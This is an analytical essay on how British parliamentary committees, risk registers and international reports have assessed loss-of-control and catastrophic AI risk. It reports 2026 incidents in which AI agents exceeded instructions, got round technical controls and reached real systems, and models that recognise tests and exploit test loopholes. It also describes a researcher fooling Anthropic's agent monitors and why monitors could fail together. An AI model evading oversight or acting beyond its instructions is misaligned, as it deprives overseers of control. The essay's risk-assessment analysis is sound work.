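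The committee judged a catastrophe unlikely but told ministers that they would probably not see one coming. It called the lack of indicators an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in 2023, to publish an assessment of the routes to catastrophe and the warning signs. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

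The peers were firmer on existential risk. In their baseline scenario, governments and companies build very capable AI into important systems to gain an advantage, then lose control of it. People might hand over decisions gradually, or the AI might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. For scale, the committee cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from an extinction-level biological event.

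The evidence on likelihood took up three short paragraphs. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell thought language models were not enough on their own because they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. However, he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said existing capabilities were meaningfully different from those an existential threat would require. In some surveys, people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

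From this the committee concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of an existential catastrophe. It thought it "almost certain" that none would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would happen within a decade. The peers did not explain how they got from the testimony to those phrases. They acknowledged that experts still disagreed about the timing, but in the executive summary they described the wider concerns as "exaggerated" and told policymakers not to be distracted by them. They also thought the government had recently concentrated too much on high-stakes AI safety and too little on commercial opportunity.

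### The committee's phrases as percentages

British intelligence analysts use the same phrases, and the probability yardstick gives each a range:

| Committee's phrase | Range on the yardstick | Chance it leaves for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not within three years | about 95% to just under 100% | up to about 5% |
| "Highly likely" not within a decade | about 80% to 90% | about 10% to 20% |
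| "Remote chance", with no date | above 0% to about 5% | up to about 5% |

The first two rows are consistent, because a yearly chance of between 1% and 2.2% gives a 10% to 20% chance over ten years and about a 3% to 6% chance over three. The third row contradicts the second, because the chance that something ever happens can't be lower than the chance that it happens in the next ten years.

The peers probably did not mean the yardstick's figures. Their chapter on risk used the register's scale for impact but did not tie its phrases about likelihood to percentages. The surveys they cited also suggest a lower chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe required human-level AI, and human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, then the chance of a catastrophe by about that date was below 10%. The peers probably used "highly likely" as most people do, to mean well above 90%.

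An official who knew the yardstick could still have taken the wording literally, as a 10% to 20% chance over ten years. That is about 5% to 11% over five years, which scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood on the risk register. The 2026 register gives a disease X pandemic the same likelihood score, and an existential catastrophe would also get the top score for impact. Nobody on the committee proposed that ranking. But the wording fits both that ranking and a risk far below 1%, so planners could not have used it to set a priority.

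The three years end in February 2027. The committee's short-term forecast has held so far, but it most likely would have even if the true chance had been 5%.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025

The UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, written by officials in the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, on 8 July 2025. It covers 26 "chronic" risks, which are slow, continuing problems that wear down the economy, national security or people's way of life. The impact of AI is one of them, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics.

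The officials decided that the usual scoring by probability and impact worked less well for chronic risks, so they gave none of the 26 a likelihood or impact score. Instead, they reviewed the literature, tested their drafts on experts, ran workshops about possible futures and mapped how each risk affects the others. Leaving out scores is reasonable for most chronic risks because, like climate change, they aren't single events whose probability anyone could estimate.

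The four-page AI entry concentrates on the most capable models. It states that rapid advances could outpace safety measures, and that the computing power developers use to train models was doubling every three to four months. The harms it describes include biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyber attacks and the use of AI to design biological weapons. Its discussion of security covers the danger of people misusing AI, but gives no scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Under longer-term uncertainties, it lists the effect on jobs and the possibility of an arms race between countries.

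The officials also advised organisations using the analysis in workshops that participants should avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", since the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. This is sensible for picturing a typical future, but it steers people away from tail risks. A few lines later, the officials recommended an opening exercise in which nobody may reject an idea as too improbable, which is much better suited to finding such risks.

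### The International AI Safety Report of February 2026

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit wanted a shared scientific account of the dangers. The second edition of that account, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led more than 30 writers, who had full discretion over the content. A panel with members from over 30 countries and international bodies advised them, and AI companies and civil society groups commented on a draft. The report summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Unlike the British risk assessment, it does not set out and score scenarios.

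The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. It classes loss of control over AI as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the report says this could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The report adds that experts differ widely on how likely this is.

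The Lords committee had also found no consensus, but it still delivered a verdict. Bengio and colleagues reported the disagreement, which gives planners less to act on but is more accurate. Disagreement is also different from agreement that a danger is remote. Suppose nine experts out of ten put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 20%. The typical answer is 0.1%, but the average is about 2%, roughly twenty times higher. One outlier strongly affects that average, and the tenth expert may be wrong, but an official would need a reason to be almost sure of that before ignoring the estimate completely.

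Some of the disagreement may come from the phrase "loss of control", which covers events of very different sizes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a research paper, sorts them into three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to meet the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
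- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

An expert who thinks deviations are certain but loss of control in the strict sense is nearly impossible could give almost any answer to a vague question about likelihood.

Bengio and colleagues were more definite about the evidence. They reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, the first of the Lords committee's three routes to catastrophe. The tests covered what a model could do, which is only part of the chance that somebody will use it to kill people, but two years earlier the committee had considered the whole route unlikely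 before 2027.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Officials who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The UN General Assembly also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). The panel released its preliminary assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts on 1 July 2026 (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues had limited their own report to the newest dangers, dropping topics such as privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI issued the second version of a framework for managing the risks of the most capable models on 19 July.

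### Where British officials recorded loss of control

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without saying yes or no (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI Risk Register held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He did not describe the scenarios or say how likely officials thought they were. Two years earlier the Lords committee had asked the government to publish an AI risk register, ideally one aligned with the national assessment.

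Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the science department, answered two related questions on 5 March. In the first answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said the government was preparing for risks that included "the possibility of very rapid progress" with transformative effects on society and national security. The renamed AI Security Institute was concentrating on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks and the ability of AI to act autonomously. Asked in the other question whether existing risk modelling for the most capable systems was adequate, Narayan replied that the institute's job was to make the evaluation of AI risk more rigorous and reliable, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

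The new register appeared on 14 July 2026. In its guide to the register, the UK government again classed AI as a chronic risk. The new entries that officials linked to technology were a broad digital failure, modelled on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and two scenarios for damage to data infrastructure. Officials mentioned AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, for example by automating cyber attacks. Departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, affect each emergency they assess.

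The guide's list of the most significant risks includes pandemics, power cuts, heatwaves and space weather, but has no entry for an AI system acting outside human control. On the same day, the Cabinet Office published a progress report on resilience. Its one paragraph about AI covered jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and faked video.

The guide defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-limited event that needs a sudden emergency response, and only acute risks get scores. Because officials treated the whole subject of AI as a chronic risk, they did not have to publish an estimate of how likely a sudden AI emergency was, though the science department's register may contain one.

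### The incidents of summer 2026

Within two months, on 7 September, Narayan, by then a more senior minister with responsibility for AI, made a written statement to Parliament. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) concerned a series of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported over the summer. While working on tasks people had set them, AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. Some got round technical controls or reached real systems outside their test environment, and some tried to get people to act on their behalf.

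Narayan gave several reasons not to overreact. All the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some test environments had been badly set up, some tasks were impossible, and some models had been told they were in a simulation. He said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. But he also noted that every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber security standards, which had not been enough to protect it.

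The incidents are strong evidence that capable agents sometimes exceed their instructions. They are weaker evidence about a catastrophe, because people were able to stop the agents. On the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they look like deviations. Even so, they weaken one of the reasons witnesses gave the Lords committee for not worrying. In 2024 Russell listed long-term planning among the abilities that AI systems lacked. The agents in these incidents worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement and chose their own approach to the task. That is still well short of a plan to overcome human resistance.

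The pace of change also makes a ten-year judgement harder to defend. The AI Security Institute had found that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a roughly fivefold increase each year. Most of the newest models were improving even faster.

Narayan wrote that if AI abilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, the result "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". He did not say how likely that was. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a response to incidents involving agents. He also listed £210 million for the cyber security of public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy, but that money is for defence against all kinds of cyber attack.

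In a second statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan told MPs that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Officials were writing plans for how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to cover the risk of losing control of AI.

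One possible change would require operators of essential services to identify and report near misses. Near misses are useful evidence when catastrophes are too rare to provide meaningful statistics, but only if the warnings reach the people who need them, which did not happen before the Three Mile Island accident.

The October statement also reported that government experts had used AI in two pilot schemes to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of computer code across 18 departments. AI can therefore help defenders as well as attackers, and a review that counted only the attackers' gains would overstate the danger. The statement doesn't show which side gains more, because nobody can tell from the number of weaknesses fixed how many the programme missed.

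Narayan said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. The AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the newest models before release. Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser who questioned the use of worst-case scenarios in 2019, chairs a new AI taskforce that reports directly to the prime minister.

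### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The MPs drew on witnesses, written evidence and official statements, including an October warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that rogue actors were interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. They set no fixed time horizon for the dangers, but aimed their recommendations at the short and medium term.

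They concluded that the most capable AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks. The dangers from misuse, loss of control and cyber attacks "may outpace our ability to understand, monitor and mitigate risk". They found ten gaps in the British system:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal power to demand access to models.
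3. No independent body verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt the use of a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
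9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The AI Security Institute can test models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. That cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act if the institute judges a model more dangerous than the company does.

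The MPs' tone was very different from that of the peers in 2024, but different people wrote the two reports and heard different witnesses, so this was not one committee changing its mind. The reports also had more in common than their headlines suggest. The peers had already asked for mandatory safety tests and warned against relying on voluntary promises. The MPs were just as keen on the economic benefits, citing estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They wanted stronger rules partly because they thought people would not adopt technology they didn't trust.

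The first gap on the list affects every earlier assessment. Britain's nuclear and flood planners can compare an estimated risk with an agreed limit. But even if all the experts accepted that AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a decade, ministers would have no official standard for judging whether that was too high.

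## Which of the past errors appear in the AI assessments

Official reviews before past disasters made eight main kinds of error. Readers can check the AI assessments for the same errors now, before anyone knows whether those assessments are right. The verdicts below also cover the risk reports that AI companies write about themselves, because British officials depend on the companies for access and information.

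| Past error | Verdict | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario for a whole class | Partly present | Loss of control has no acute scenario in the public risk register |
| A short or mild record | Present | The Lords committee relied on what the systems of 2023 could not do |
| Safeguards treated as independent | Absent | Nobody has multiplied the chances that AI safeguards fail |
| Argument error ignored | Partly present | The Lords committee's report, and Anthropic's reports on its own models |
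| Firms tested singly | Partly present | Companies' own reports, and tests of single models |
| Caveats lost in summaries | Present | The Lords committee's conclusions and publicity |
| More proof demanded before acting | Partly present | Ministers promised binding rules in 2024, but testing is still voluntary |
| Incentives to play the risk down | Present | The science department both promotes AI and assesses its dangers |

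### Scenarios and records

British pandemic planners used one influenza scenario to represent every pandemic. The public register has no acute scenario for loss of control of AI. The UK government's guide to the 2026 edition lists seven new entries, none of them about loss of control: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a broad digital failure, two kinds of damage to data infrastructure, interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network. Defence Online (2026) also counted seven additions, so the guide's list is complete. In February 2026, Jarvis had told an MP that the science department's separate AI register included loss-of-control scenarios.

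The classified national assessment may also contain such scenarios, since officials keep some sensitive risks out of the public version. So they have thought about the danger, but nobody outside government can see how they scored it or compare it with a pandemic or a power cut. In 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee acknowledged in a footnote that AI might be both a chronic and an acute risk.

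The closest public entry is digital failure, meaning a broad IT outage. Plans for an outage would help in some AI emergencies, just as mortuary plans for influenza helped with Covid-19. But an AI system, unlike an outage, may react to the people trying to stop it, and some of the agents in the summer's incidents had got round technical controls.

The peers' own report contains a clearer error, similar to ERCOT's use of three winters to set its allowance for broken power plants. The peers wrote 14 months after ChatGPT brought language models to the public, and they based much of their reassurance on what such models could not yet do. They wrote that systems capable of posing an existential risk "do not yet exist" and cited Russell's evidence that current models could not make and carry out long-term plans. They also noted research suggesting that no model could yet move around the internet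 semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated hacking.

By the summer of 2026, AI agents were working for hours or days with little human involvement, and some had reached real systems outside their tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, has investigated how agents reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

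Evidence about biological weapons also became outdated quickly. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. RAND published that result in 2024, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices.

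None of this refutes the peers' ten-year forecast, which has more than seven years left to run. Russell called long-term planning a prerequisite for overcoming human resistance, though it may not be enough. But a forecast based on a missing ability depends on how long AI systems lack it, and Russell had declined to say with any certainty that developing it would take more than 20 years. Bengio and colleagues handled this point better in 2026, judging that current systems lacked the abilities needed for full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas.

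The peers wrote in paragraph 141 that there were "no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities". In paragraph 155 they hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding grew and developers acted responsibly. Without warning indicators, a few quiet years would be weak evidence that the danger was low, much as the lack of human cases in 1989 was weak evidence that mad cow disease was safe for people. Also, a reviewer who expects new evidence to lower an estimate should lower it already. The peers may have meant that other people were too concerned, but then they needed an argument for that.

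The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, and Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) reproduces the speeches. Lord Strasburger, who was not on the committee, said he was "not happy to rely on hope where existential risk is concerned". Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, thought the overall assessment looked sound but noted that the models' ability to work autonomously was growing. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) took up indications and warning, which McLean had told the committee nobody had yet spelled out.

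### Safeguards, arguments and firms

Reactor analysts multiplied the chances that separate safeguards would fail, as if nothing could disable them all at once. The official AI assessments do not repeat this error, because none of them gives the chance that any safeguard will fail. British officials have taken a step in the right direction by requiring departments to show how AI could worsen each emergency they assess, which treats AI as a possible shared cause.

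The error could easily appear once somebody starts calculating. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, testing the software that watches its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once, so METR thought the task would be very hard for current models.

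That is good evidence about current models, but it depends heavily on one safeguard, the ability to read a model's reasoning. If a future model could plan without writing the plan down, several monitors might fail together. A model that could recognise tests could likewise make many of them unreliable at once. An analyst who counted each monitor and test as a separate barrier would then understate the risk, perhaps by a large factor.

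The peers' wording, "highly likely" rather than "certain", allowed for the argument being wrong, but their advice to ministers did not take that possibility into account. Suppose they were 90% sure of the argument that existing kinds of AI could not cause an existential catastrophe, and would have put the chance at 5% over ten years if the argument was wrong. The total chance would then be at least 0.5%, or about 0.25% over five years, which scores 2 for likelihood on the risk register instead of the minimum. These figures are only illustrative, because the peers did not give their own.

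In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that surveys like Anthropic's seldom produce well-calibrated answers. It also says the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. The conclusion may still be true, but readers can't rely on the report as the reason to believe it.

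In its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not yet think the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems.

In November METR reviewed the August report and found that it understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought this was mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic's measure, by contrast, concerned the speed of the work. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,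 saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the data.

Anthropic's self-assessment erred on the reassuring side, and an outside reviewer said so within three months, whereas at Oroville Dam nobody corrected the mistake about the rock until the hillside washed away. But the reviewer's correction depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing much that it did not have to, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst.

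Each of these reports covers one company, much as the Federal Reserve calculated each bank's losses separately. To fix this, METR planned in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess the risk of loss of control at each company and combine the results into an industry-wide assessment. Its first such report, in 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Adding up four companies is an improvement, but the hardest part of the banking problem was how firms react to one another. An AI company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so its caution depends partly on what other companies do. Strasburger told the House that competition and commercial pressure were so strong that anything that could be done would be done somewhere. An assessor who assumed that every company would keep its current safety practices would miss that pressure.

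### Wording, delay and incentives

In the mad cow episode, ministers gradually dropped the scientists' qualifications. Something similar happened inside the Lords report, as a reader can see by comparing the peers' discussion with the formal conclusions a few paragraphs later:

| Subject | In the discussion | In the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks within three years | "less likely" | "not likely" |
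| Existential risk at any time | "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" | no mention |
| Experts' views on existential risk | a matter of "debate and concern for some" | a hope that concern will decline |

The first change, from "less likely" to "not likely", is small, but it turned a comparison with nearer dangers into a judgement about the catastrophes themselves. The wording became stronger again in the executive summary, which described the wider concerns as "exaggerated". At the launch, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks".

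The peers kept some of the caveats, including the statement that catastrophes could not be ruled out, and put the missing warning indicators into a formal conclusion, where busy readers were more likely to see them.

TEPCO asked for another study and did nothing in the meantime. British ministers have done more, but they have been slow to turn promises into law. In the 2024 debate Lord Vallance, by then science minister, said the government was committed to binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most capable models and, after an extensive consultation, to putting the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. He said voluntary testing was the right approach because it had made the big companies want to come to the institute. Two years later, the Commons committee found that the government still had no legal power to demand access to a model.

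There was a reasonable case for waiting. Viscount Camrose, the previous AI minister, warned that detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon become obsolete. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, unintentionally gave an example. He told the House that less than ten months after the committee reported on "large language models", the name no longer fitted because developers had moved on to systems that also learned from images, video and sound.

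Delay may also be more dangerous with AI than it was at Fukushima, where the yearly chance of a great tsunami did not depend on when TEPCO acted. If a danger stays at 0.1% a year, a three-year delay carries a risk of about 0.3%. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the risk is about 0.7%. Nobody knows whether the danger from AI is growing like that, but the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible are growing quickly.

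The incentives also look similar. The science department promotes an industry whose dangers it assesses, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Its AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason not to offend them, though nobody has shown that this changed any result.

The Lords committee also took evidence from people with a commercial interest in AI. It quoted Blunsom as seeing no strong existential risk from language models. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, he introduced himself to the peers as the chief scientist of "a company that builds large language models and sells them". He is also an Oxford professor, and he may well have been right. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, Ian Hogarth, then chair of the government's AI taskforce, raised the companies' conflict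 of interest, and the peers themselves warned about groupthink and companies gaining too much influence over their regulators.

The committee may have faced a milder pressure from within. Lord Griffiths, a member, told the House that Wooldridge, the specialist adviser, had urged the peers at the outset to focus on the positive side, and that he himself had dissented. Wooldridge may have wanted only to correct alarming press coverage. Still, advice about which way to lean is better given after the committee has heard the evidence.

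### Where the comparison fails

The past reviewers misread the record of earlier events. ERCOT knew about the 2011 freeze, British health officials knew about SARS, and Japanese geologists had found the sand left by the Jogan tsunami. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so AI assessors can't use the usual remedy of looking further back or in other places. The summer's incidents are a start, but nobody knows how the frequency of small incidents relates to the frequency of very large ones.

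The experts are also more divided than in most of the earlier cases. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and trying to persuade one another:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

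A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more, so for them this was hardly a tail risk. In his reply to the 2024 debate, Vallance quoted Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, who called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and contrasted him with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner who thinks it is time to confront the danger. Officials therefore have to decide what to do when experts disagree about whether a danger is remote. Most of the earlier reviews did not face such a wide split.

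The Lords report that called the fears exaggerated dates from February 2024, and later documents no longer dismiss the danger. Eight days after Jarvis answered the question about the register, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that many experts took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. A House of Lords Library briefing calls the likelihood and impact uncertain. By December 2026, the 2024 report was outdated as evidence of how the government described the risk, but a complaint about its delay would still be partly justified.

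These errors come from reviews that disasters later discredited, so finding one in an AI assessment weakens its reassurance but doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before officials can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price, a former director of a Cambridge centre on existential risk, thinks people who dismiss the danger from AI have usually not asked whether it is improbable enough to ignore. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present harms.

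Price compares two institutions that set the burden of proof differently. Emergency doctors would rather treat many people who aren't having a heart attack than miss someone who is, while criminal courts would rather let some guilty people go than convict an innocent person. Since wrongly ignoring an existential risk would be the worst mistake of all, Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. He takes no position on how likely the catastrophe is.

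Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. Price uses this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The limit is lenient by his own principle, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, while the figure for a single flight is far less than one. Price also doesn't say whether the limit applies to each year, each model or the whole history of AI, which greatly affects how strict it is.

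Under Price's rule, calling an existential catastrophe a remote chance did not justify the peers' advice that ministers shouldn't let it distract them. But the rule can't settle how much to spend or on what, and taken to an extreme it would make officials chase any story with a big enough death toll. Price guards against that by listening to experts where one can identify them. This works less well when the experts disagree, and he accepts that there are major figures on both sides. He also notes that the engineers who warned about Challenger's rubber rings had worked on the machine they thought would fail, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems that nobody has built.

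Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put the burden of proof on whoever gives the probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do that for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and the tournament shows how widely judgements differ. The AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least a hundred times the forecasters' lower-quartile estimate.

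Forecasters' track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. An assessor would need around 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that this forecaster is worse under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. Someone who exaggerates every tiny risk can therefore have an excellent track record for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would push the published estimates up.

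Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the probability estimates is convincing, but it applies just as much to reassuring ones. The claim that something is "highly likely" not to happen within a decade is also a probability with no record or theory behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons aside because people who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates. A reader commenting on the essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they could be confident that restrictions were likely to increase it.

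Both sides of this dispute can be right, because they have different decisions in mind. Price is asking whether to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly opposing limits on development. A precaution is worth buying if the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, is more than it costs. For an invented catastrophe that would cost £50 billion, and precautions that would prevent it completely:

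| Precaution | Cost | Worth buying if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and incident reports | £50 million | 0.1% |
| Compulsory outside tests | £500 million | 1% |
| A limited halt to development | £5 billion | 10% |

Two forecasters who put the chance at 0.12% and 12% would both buy the first precaution, but only the one at 12% would buy the other two. Buying the first precaution is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which is that governments choose policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. But if that precaution prevented only a tenth of the loss, the chance would have to be above 1% to justify it, and the forecaster at 0.12% would no longer buy it.

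The peers who worried about overreaction had real economic costs in mind. Stowell told the House that the "greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities". Lord Ranger said he had heard a member of the European Parliament who worked on the European Union's AI law say that the law had "created a barrier to entry". AI companies already employed more than 60,000 people in Britain. Rules written for large firms hurt small ones most.

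These are good arguments against broad rules and weaker ones against testing a few very large models. Stowell still wanted mandatory tests for the riskiest models, as her committee had recommended, and asked only that the tests spare new companies. Although the committee had called the fears exaggerated, it was stricter on testing than the minister who replied to it.

### Putting a price on an event that has never happened

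Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three Harvard students have proposed a method for assessing AI catastrophes that have no precedent. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who looks only at history covers just the first group, which is empty for AI catastrophes.

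They want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team to estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost using insurers' methods. Officials would then combine the results, and the two teams would repeat the exercise regularly. Each round would identify some disasters that no one had imagined before.

The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Z is the loss from each one, the total loss is

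X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simplest case, the expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. Suppose the writers produce two scenarios. The pricing team gives the first a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of £40 billion, and the second a 1 in 1,000 chance and a cost of £300 billion. The expected losses are £200 million and £300 million a year, or £500 million in total, whereas an analyst relying on the record alone would have estimated zero.

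Keeping the teams apart matters because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it plausible. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. A scenario that needs five separate steps, each with an even chance, has about a 3% chance of happening. The method can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as draw attention to neglected ones. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to include many causes and possible countermeasures, which also helps the team estimating the probabilities see where a precaution would stop the sequence. That team would have to watch for steps with a shared cause. If one new ability made all five steps likely, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would repeat the reactor analysts' mistake.

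Carpenter and colleagues say the method also can't remove the deepest uncertainty, because some disasters will stay unimagined however often the teams meet. Their simple formula assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant rate and that their sizes are unrelated, which is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months. Their extended version covers risks that emerge or change over time, but the pricing team would still have no past claims to work from, so its probabilities would be judgements of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

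The best precedent shows how to estimate a disaster's impact, but not its likelihood. Under an American terrorism insurance programme, the government has asked insurers to assume that a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and to estimate their losses given the time, the wind and the amount of explosive. Insurers could estimate the cost of an attack that had never happened because they didn't have to say how likely it was. British officials could do the same for loss of control by giving a published scenario an impact score and marking its likelihood as unknown.
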